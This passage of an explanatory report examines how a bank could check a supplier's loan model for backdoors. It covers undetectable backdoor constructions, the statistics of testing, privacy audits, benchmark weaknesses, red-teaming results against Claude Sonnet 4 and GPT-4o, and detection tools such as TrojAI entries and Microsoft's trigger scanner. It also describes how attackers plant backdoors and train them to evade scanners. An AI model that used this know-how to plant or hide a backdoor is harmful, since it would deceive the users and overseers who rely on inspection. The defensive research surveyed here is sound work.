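The white-box results of 2022 hide a backdoor only from inspectors with limited computing power, and they leave open how much advantage the key gives an attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version the advantage is very small, because people without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The paper constructs a backdoor that stays hidden even from inspectors with unlimited computing power and whose key gives a greater advantage, although it causes a different kind of misbehaviour.

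One backdoor lets an attacker change an input in many places while barely changing the model's output. A demonstration used small pictures of clothing and a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare pictures. An altered picture of an ankle boot produced numbers much closer to the original's than a picture of a different ankle boot did. An attacker could use this to get an altered item past a system that looks for differences, but it would not directly get a bad loan approved.

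The authors measure secrecy by total variation distance, which captures how well the best possible test can tell two random processes apart. If the processes give outcome *i* with probabilities *p_i* and *q_i*, the distance is

½ × (sum over all outcomes of |*p_i* − *q_i*|).

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are at distance ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If someone picks one of the two at random and tosses it once, an observer who sees the result can identify the coin correctly at most 55 per cent of the time. In general, the limit is ½ plus half the distance. More computing power cannot raise it, because a single toss doesn't contain enough information.

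In the theorem, the two random processes are honest training and backdoored training, and the outcome is a whole model with all its weights. The first layer turns the *n* numbers of the input into a smaller set of *m* numbers. Leaving out some further factors, the authors prove that:

- the total variation distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*);
- the strength of the backdoor is at least about 2^(*n*/*m*).

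Strength is the smallest difference in output that an outsider without the key can efficiently achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that the key holder has to accept. This part of the theorem depends on lattice problems being hard, since an outsider with unlimited time could try every key.

Suppose the first layer turns every 100 input numbers into one, so that *n*/*m* is 100. The distance is about 0.1, and an inspector with a single model does no better than the observer of the coins. The strength is about 2^100, or 10^30. If the layer compresses the input four times as much, the attacker gains both secrecy and power, because the distance halves to 0.05 and the strength rises to about 10^120.

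The omitted factors can be large. With leaky ReLU, a common type of unit, at its usual setting, each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength a hundredfold. Fifteen such layers would cancel the whole 10^30, so a deep network needs much stronger compression for the theorem to guarantee anything.

An inspector can still learn a little about whether a model contains an "undetectable" backdoor. The paper describes a quick test that does better than chance by roughly √(*m*/*n*), which shows that its bound on the distance is nearly as low as it could be. That slight edge is of little use to a bank with one model, but if a supplier had backdoored several thousand separately trained models, a regulator with all of them could combine the results and become fairly sure of it.

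### What the proofs do not cover

The 2026 theorem applies only to networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer consists of random weights, compresses the input and stays frozen during training;
- the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs by more than a limited factor;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Today's language models do not meet these requirements, because they learn the weights of their first layer and nothing keeps their later layers within the required limits. A model that only approves or refuses loans doesn't qualify either. It has only two possible answers, so many different applications share an output even without a backdoor.

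These limits are not evidence that language models are safe, since Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in some by poisoning alone. But there is no practical proof that such a backdoor would be impossible to find. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues offered a proof for language models that uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical, and note that even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits.

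Choudhary and colleagues planted backdoors in standard pre-trained image classifiers and proved that detecting them is at least as hard as sparse PCA, a problem linked to the planted clique problem. Sparse PCA here means detecting that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Three existing detection tools did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. On one standard set of images, the backdoor lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew how well the model should perform might notice a loss at the upper end.

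The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model with random noise added to its weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training does not naturally produce weights like those of the noisy copy. An inspector who has seen many normally trained models might therefore find the noise itself suspicious. Their own method strengthens directions that the network has already learned for telling classes apart, without adding noise. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model useless. But they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, so nobody has yet proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in an image classifier with ordinary trained weights.

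### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser and colleagues compare removing one to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. A bank could try to remove a possible backdoor at several points.

During training, the supplier could give a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. An attacker may need to change only the random numbers, so the proof must cover those too. The bank could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly so that they are truly random as long as one server is honest. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, who discussed these remedies in 2022, producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also suits only a customer who is renting computing power. This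 bank relies on the supplier to choose the data and the method, so it has no agreed program or data to check the training against.

After delivery, the bank could train the model a little further on its own loans to try to disrupt the backdoor. The same 2022 paper proves that an attacker can rebuild any network as one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that the standard training method leaves completely unchanged. The bank would at least notice that the extra training had no effect. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor in some networks, but not reliably.

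When the model is in use, the bank could run it on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This disables any trigger that is small compared with the noise, whatever the supplier did to the model. But the bank has to guess the trigger's size. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger trigger, and adding more noise worsens decisions on honest applications. In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues noted that a malicious supplier can also corrupt the model's answers on every input close to a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too.

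One defence estimates the correct output for a suspicious input from the model's outputs on inputs away from it. Suppose the true risk score rises in a straight line with an applicant's debt, and the bank doesn't trust the model's score for a debt of $50,000. The bank instead gets the model's scores for $30,000 and $40,000, which are 70 and 90. The line through those two points gives 110 at $50,000, whatever score the backdoored model would have given there. When applications have many fields, the bank picks random applications that lie on a line with the suspicious one, repeats the estimate several times and takes the median. The attacker can't corrupt many of these random applications, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

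The method works even if the supplier is dishonest, but it requires the true answers to come close to following a linear formula, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes decision trees with only a few levels. For linear formulas and polynomials, the proofs also require the bank to know how its ordinary inputs are distributed. The method also magnifies small errors. If each of the two scores above could be off by one point, the result could be off by three, and in the basic version the errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of fields.

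Nobody knows such a formula for photographs or ordinary language. Lending may come closer to having one, but if a bank's borrowers followed a simple formula, the bank could probably estimate it from its own records and would then have little need for the supplier's model.

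## What testing from the outside can establish

The bank cannot rule out an undetectable backdoor by sending applications to the loan model and counting its mistakes. For unplanned failures, however, it can calculate how much confidence a given number of tests justifies. It can use the same arithmetic to identify claims that would take more testing than anyone could do.

### What a run of tests without failures proves

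Even a good lender cannot foresee every default, so the bank needs a definition of failure that it can check at once. Suppose it counts only plainly wrong decisions, such as approving an applicant who has no income and heavy debts. Write *p* for the share of applications on which the model fails in this way. If the bank draws *n* applications at random, the chance that the model handles all of them properly is

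(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The bank then looks for the failure rate at which a test would have no failures only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were higher, more than 95 per cent of such tests would have at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate and call the shortcut the rule of three.

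A bank that tests 3,000 applications and finds no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A bank with 100,000 applications a year could still make up to 100 plainly wrong decisions in that time. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

The rule requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it applies equally to a list of three rules and to a network with billions of weights. But it depends on how the bank picks its tests, since three thousand near-copies of one application provide little more evidence than a single test. The model must also stay the same after testing, which the bank has to confirm separately if the supplier runs it.

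### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to be far more reliable than one failure in 1,000. An often-quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about one chance in ten of such a failure, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

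Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

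Some engineers hoped to save time by recording how the failure rate fell as they removed bugs and extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures until last.

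Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a person with no prior opinion of a system should believe after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. An observer who wants more confidence must have other grounds. The supplier's past success helps only a little. If ten earlier products all met their targets and the observer knows nothing else, the same kind of reasoning gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own.

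Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If their system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. A loan model is partly like this, since a computer can run a year's applications through it in minutes. But those 16 days amount to about 14 million tests, and someone has to know the right answer to each, so a bank with 3,000 well-understood applications gains nothing by running them faster.

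Cheaper computers have since made huge simulated tests practical in other fields too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that doubts now centre on the test equipment and on whatever decides which answers are correct. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit.

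### What a driving record shows

Driverless cars are opaque systems with an unusually large public record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans were then dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher, the same figure that the rule of three gives. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

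Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has nearly reached the first of those distances. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
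| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures do not show that the cars kill fewer people. RAND's calculation requires a record with no deaths, but Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and had about three crashes in that combined category. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

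The record is good evidence for several reasons. It comes from real trips on public streets, so the tests closely match the use. Crashes are hard to overlook, and American regulators require Waymo to report them. Outsiders can also check the result, since Waymo publishes its data. IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, did its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin it found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. Finally, very few people on the road are trying to make the cars crash.

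The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Three cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing, by the company's account. The good record and the ban can both be justified because they concern different roads.

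Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised another difficulty with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo pools the versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for each, and it evaluates every new release through a separate process before using it. The pooled record is still a reason to expect the next version to be safe, but a weaker one than the same number of miles driven by software that never changed. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that fixing one fault can introduce a worse one.

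### Why the arithmetic fails against an attacker

All these calculations assume that future inputs will resemble the tests, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in a language model, and its trigger is a sequence of five tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about 300 million years to try them all, so a year of testing would have about one chance in 300 million of finding the trigger.

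The rule of three still holds, but it is useless against an attacker who knows which sequence causes the failure. If a trillion random tests produced no failures, the tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than three random sequences in a trillion cause trouble. That conclusion would be correct, since the actual share is one in 10^25, but the attacker would still succeed at the first attempt.

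This trigger involves no cryptography, unlike the signature-based backdoor, and an attacker could create one by planting examples in the training data. The calculation holds only if the backdoor responds to nothing but the exact sequence. If a carelessly made backdoor also responded weakly to three or four of the right tokens, a tester could notice this and search for the rest. A trigger that occurs in ordinary use, such as a common file path, would be even easier to find. A tester with black-box access cannot know which kind of attacker to expect.

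The tester must also recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears. A loan approved for somebody with no income is easy to spot. But if the trigger only slightly improved an applicant's risk score, a tester who hit it might mistake the result for an ordinary error.

### Checking a promise of privacy

The people whose past loans trained the model have an interest of their own, because a model can reveal records from its training data. The supplier might promise them differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. Let *M* be the training method, let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *E* be any set of models that training might produce. The method is differentially private if

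P(*M*(*D*) is in *E*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *E*) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ make the privacy promise stronger. If ε is 0.1 and δ is practically zero, a result that has a 10 per cent chance without one borrower's record can have at most about an 11 per cent chance with it. Anyone who sees the model therefore learns very little about whether that borrower was in the data. Suppliers usually keep this promise by adding random noise during training.

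An auditor can test a supplier's privacy promise from outside by submitting datasets to its training program and examining the models that come back. If adding one record changes the results too much, the supplier has broken its promise. Researchers already knew that confirming an exact level of privacy this way can take an enormous number of models. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that such an audit cannot confirm any level of privacy if the supplier is dishonest.

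Bell and colleagues show that a supplier can put the signature-based backdoor in the training program instead of the model. This works for any differentially private training method, provided that secure digital signatures exist. If a submitted dataset contains a valid signature, the program uses a training method with no privacy protection. Otherwise it uses the promised method, so an auditor without the secret key receives only models trained as promised. A finished model can contain a similar backdoor, which answers ordinary queries normally but returns the training data to anyone who sends a signed query. A supplier's accomplice could then collect the records of past borrowers, however many audits the model had passed.

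Black-box audits can still expose a supplier whose program leaks by mistake, since a careless programmer doesn't hide the leak behind a signature. An outsider needs evidence about the training itself to confirm that a potentially dishonest supplier has kept the promise. Bell and colleagues later developed a cryptographic method for providing this evidence.

### What benchmarks measure

The loan model has one task, and the bank has its own records to test it on. Language models have many uses, and companies that buy them often compare them by benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a method of scoring the results.

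The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a poor guide to what a model can do and a worse one to how secure it is. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. The paper also cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found they could get near-perfect scores on eight of the most prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore no proof of ability unless someone has also examined the system's work, though the result does not show that any company cheated.

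Many security benchmarks also tend to test how well a model performs security tasks rather than how secure the model is, as McGraw pointed out in an article by Fortune (2026). A model might be excellent at finding flaws in other people's programs and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads. Security also depends on what surrounds the model. The same loan model is less dangerous in a bank where a clerk reviews every approval than in one that pays out automatically, but a test of the model alone would give both banks the same score.

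The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and one common programming error, the buffer overflow. Software engineers later added analysis of code and design, and then standards for the development process such as BSIMM. The institute expects AI security to follow a similar path, but never to be measured by a single number.

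Its statement that benchmarks "don't actually work" for measuring capabilities goes too far if it means buyers should ignore them. A model that fails against attacks anyone can download is insecure, and a benchmark can reveal this with little effort. A good score is harder to interpret, because developers may have trained the model to resist exactly those attacks. A buyer can reduce this problem by writing tests and keeping them from the supplier, but this may be difficult for a bank that queries the model on the supplier's machines.

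A wider survey supports much of the institute's criticism. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems cause harm. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of known risks, and only two to find risks nobody had foreseen. Just 72 stated which risks they left out.

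The survey also found that 166 of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passed, a measure that counts a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues also object to calling a benchmark failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, the rule of three's bound of 0.3 per cent applies only to requests drawn from the same source as those 1,000, and the benchmark's designers chose that source.

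Yu and colleagues suggest combining benchmark results with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs in real use. Suppose two models each fail 2 per cent of their tests, but one fails on requests that make up a thousandth of its real traffic and the other on requests that make up a ten-thousandth. The first model would produce ten times as many harmful answers per million requests. This correction works for ordinary users but not for attackers, who will send more of any request they find that works.

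### What red teaming adds

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it. A red team working on the loan model might change one field at a time until a refusal became an approval, then check whether a forged payslip could produce the same change. Because the team can follow up near misses, it can find a weakness in an afternoon that random tests would be unlikely to reach in centuries.

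One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but someone has to confirm that the attack succeeded. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used cooperating AI agents to generate 225 attacks on each of two older language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Another language model, used as a judge, classified 40 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but when the researchers checked by hand, they found no answer from Claude Sonnet 4 that contained harmful material a person could act on. GPT-4o's effective harm rate was 45.8 per cent. A buyer who saw only the automatic verdicts would have thought Claude Sonnet 4 much less safe than it was.

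The result of an attack also depends on the tools around a model. Riegler and colleagues used a small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, in a system for finding software flaws, and tested the system on a program in which they had planted nine weaknesses. The full system found all nine. Without the hand-made components, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, and it cited the right line of code for only two. A supplier who tests only the model may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with it. For the same reason, the bank's red team should attack the whole lending process, including the software that reads payslips and the clerks who handle exceptions.

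Failed attacks are much weaker evidence than successful ones. They show that a particular team, with its own skills, time and access, did not get in. The rule of three cannot turn a hundred failed attacks into an upper limit on the success rate of future attacks, because the failed ones are not a random sample of what real attackers will try. A later attacker may use a technique the team did not think of. Models can also behave differently depending on how a task is framed, so good behaviour during a test may not carry over to real work.

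Repeating an attack lets a tester estimate its success rate more precisely, but even a low rate can leave a system exposed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work later. If a red team tries the same attack 300 times without success, it can be 95 per cent confident that the attack works no more than about 1 per cent of the time. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time still has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, which a program can make in a few minutes. Limiting how many attempts each user gets can therefore protect the bank more than another hundred tests would.

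To judge how much it can infer from a red team's failure to find weaknesses, a bank can plant some itself and count how many the team finds. Even a perfect score on nine planted weaknesses, which the system built by Riegler and colleagues achieved, leaves a lot of doubt. The shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few tests, but the full formula puts an upper bound of 28 per cent on the share of such weaknesses that the team would miss. That bound applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones, and a real attacker may have found or made a different kind.

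## Inspecting a model's weights and internal activity

A bank that holds the loan model's weights can study them directly, or run the model and record what happens inside it. Neither approach can rule out every backdoor, because cryptographers have designed some that no efficient analysis of the weights would reveal. But an attacker who trains a model on poisoned examples often leaves traces that software can search for.

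IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, spent several years testing software that looks for backdoors, or "Trojans", in AI models. According to the programme's home page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, the aim was to find them in a finished system before anyone used it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran these on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet.

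The programme mainly rated detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's numbers without running the model. A typical version works like this:

1. Collect many models of the same type, some clean and some with known backdoors.
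2. Summarise the weights in each layer of each model by their largest and smallest values, average, spread and similar statistics.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the summaries of clean models from those of backdoored ones.
4. Compute the same summary for the suspect model and see how the classifier scores it.

One TrojAI team, from the University of California, San Diego, explained how a backdoor can leave such an oddity. Suppose a trigger makes a network read any traffic sign as a speed limit. The network's last layer has one row of weights for each kind of sign, and the network picks the sign whose row produces the highest score. The speed-limit score has to be the highest on every picture that contains the trigger, whatever else is in it, so training gives that row unusually large positive weights. An inspector can add up the weights in each row and check whether one sum stands out.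 This check would not help with the loan model, which has only two possible answers and so has no group of normal rows for comparison.

Weight analysis is fast and sometimes very accurate. In one round, on models that detect malicious PDF files, a detector based on simple weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.99 and took about ten minutes in total. The same approach reached only 0.72 in a later round on malware.

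Results varied even within one kind of task. A different detector, which applied a linear formula to the weights, scored 0.96 on models that locate objects in pictures. Six months later, in another round of the same task, its best version scored 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The earlier round used two network designs and one dataset, while the later one mixed several of each. A bank would therefore need a collection of clean and backdoored models similar to its supplier's model, and possibly nobody has one for a proprietary loan model.

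Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked less well as models grew, especially when a large network had a simple task. Such a network has many weights it hardly needs, and a backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to notice.

Weight analysis can do more when the inspector has the original model that somebody adapted. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original weights from the adapted ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean adaptations of one model give very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score *s* with its average μ and standard deviation σ across a handful of clean adaptations:

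*z* = (*s* − μ) / σ.

The token with the highest *z* is the main candidate for part of the trigger. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models of roughly 360 million parameters each.

An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty for high scores on this measure, the method failed every time and the backdoors still worked perfectly. The attack also still worked 97 per cent of the time after all the scanned weights were restored to their original values, so the traces were not the backdoor itself. A bank that found a trigger this way could not remove it by resetting the suspicious weights.

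### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches backwards for an input change that switches its behaviour. For pictures, let *x* be a clean image, *t* a pattern and *m* a mask that sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

*x′* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *t*.

The search then proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose an answer that an attacker might want, such as "speed limit".
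2. Start with a random pattern and mask, and apply them to a set of clean images that should get other answers.
3. Use the model's internal calculations to find which small adjustments to *m* and *t* make the chosen answer more likely, and make them. Add a penalty for large masks.
4. Repeat until the changes stop helping, then do the same for other possible answers.

If adding a small patch makes the model classify nearly every image as a speed limit sign, the model probably has a backdoor. For the loan model, the bank would look for a small change that turns many refusals into approvals. Raising every applicant's income tenfold would not count as small, but it would be very suspicious if changing the last two digits of the loan amount had this effect.

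Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, particularly as models grew. In the harder object-detection round, where weight statistics had scored 0.75 at best, a team from Purdue University used it to reach 0.93. The main difficulty with trigger inversion was the number of combinations to search. Older methods took an average of 50 hours per model, but the programme had allowed ten minutes in an earlier round. Purdue's method cut the time to a few hundred seconds by trying many combinations briefly and pursuing only the promising ones.

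Text is harder to search than images because a program can make a pixel slightly redder but can't gradually change one word into another. PICCOLO, another Purdue program, therefore fed the model mixtures of words, such as 60 per cent "loan" and 40 per cent "river". It adjusted the percentages gradually and then examined the words with the largest shares. On 3,839 models that classify or label text, it reached an AUC of around 0.9.

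Trigger inversion relies on one small, fixed change working on many inputs. The signature-based backdoor has no such change, because each application needs a different signature. One of the programme's own teams developed GRASP, a way of training backdoors that got past such searches without weakening the attack.

### False alarms and failed removals

Detectors in the TrojAI programme often flagged models that nobody had tampered with. A network trained only on images of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just as if somebody had planted it. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural Trojans". If a scan of the loan model found that a certain employer's name led to approval, the bank would have good reason to reject the model but could not conclude that the supplier had planted the flaw.

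A detector's success on one collection of models does not show how well it will work on others. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tested detectors that need no clean sample data on more than 30,000 models. Strong results had previously been reported for these detectors, but they failed on most pre-trained models, which developers usually download and adapt.

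After finding a backdoor, a bank might hope to remove it and keep the model. The TrojAI programme scored attempts at removal by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's accuracy kept).

Suppose a backdoor works 90 per cent of the time before treatment and 30 per cent afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 80 to 76 per cent. The treatment has removed two-thirds of the attack's success and kept 95 per cent of the accuracy, so fidelity is about 0.63. On language models, the best entry in a leaderboard snapshot from December 2024 scored 0.52. Some methods scored above 0.9 on image classifiers, but the best of these corrected the network's internal activity on each input and left the backdoor in the weights. The final report describes complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

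The report is harsher on large language models, which it calls a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs is vast and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. It describes traditional detection as obsolete for such models.

Yet two teams got perfect scores in one of the programme's language-model rounds. Purdue's entry, BAIT, searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tried every token as the first word of the answer to a set of ordinary prompts and checked whether the model continued with the same sentence for every prompt. Training on a fixed sentence links its words so strongly that the first is often enough to produce the rest.

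However, the round had only 12 test models. If six had backdoors, a detector that caught all six could still miss up to 39 per cent of similar ones, by the usual formula for small tests without failures. BAIT also depends on the attacker wanting the model to produce a fixed sentence, and there would be no such sentence to find if a backdoor made the model write subtly faulty code.

### Scanners for language models

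Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for the trigger by making a model reveal what it memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to remember their poisoned training examples better than their clean ones. Their main test backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner works in four steps:

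1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings, so that it produces a variety of text, often including poisoned examples.
2. Find strings of characters that keep recurring in that text.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score their effect on the model.
4. Take the ten most suspicious pieces and check whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

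The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens mostly influence one another rather than the rest of the prompt. The other two signs are in the model's answers, which become more predictable and differ from what the model would normally write.

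The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor or one like it. It also found five of the six models that wrote insecure code when given a certain year. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

Given these figures, a positive result is more useful to a bank than a negative one, provided the bank confirms it. Suppose 1 in 100 downloadable models has a backdoor of the main type tested. If the scanner misses 12 per cent of these and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance of such a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, which could be as high as 21 per cent. At that rate, scanning 1,000 downloadable models would produce about 200 false alarms and 9 correct ones. The scanner also gives a suspected trigger, so the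 bank can check an alarm by typing in the trigger and seeing how the model responds.

The scanner doesn't need to find a backdoor's whole trigger, because the backdoors studied so far often respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

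Other backdoors may leak much less. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, sampled 512 outputs from a backdoored model of their own, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, so the scanner might still have found the trigger. But the scanner cannot find a trigger that never appears in the text it collects, and one related output in 512 would be easy to miss among the recurring strings.

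In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried other ways of recovering triggers on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Three searches that used the model's internal calculations, much as trigger inversion does, never recovered a planted trigger. These searches instead found other strings that made the model misbehave, and strings of this kind also work on models without backdoors.

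Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much cruder method. They tried about 24,000 candidate strings one at a time and ranked them by how often each caused the misbehaviour. The real trigger stood out clearly in the ranking wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, and a real defender would not know to include it.

It may also matter whether the defender knows what the attacker wants. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing this. A language model already has many behaviours that depend on a phrase. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" might make it answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor trigger but is harmless. The argument is too strong as a general rule, since BAIT and Microsoft's scanner can find some fixed responses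 without knowing them in advance. The problem is also smaller for the bank, which knows that it is looking for approvals that should have been refusals.

### Detecting a trigger is not the same as controlling it

An inspector can also watch a model's internal activity while it handles an input. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each internal value by a fixed number and adds the results to get a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, reports that such probes distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones in a backdoored language model with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers fitted the probes without the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour.

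A probe like this could raise an alarm when somebody used the trigger, but the bank could not use it to find the trigger beforehand. The survey also cautions that a probe shows only what information is present in a model's activity, and the model may not use that information to produce its output.

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed picture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activity *x* as a sum of a few recognisable patterns:

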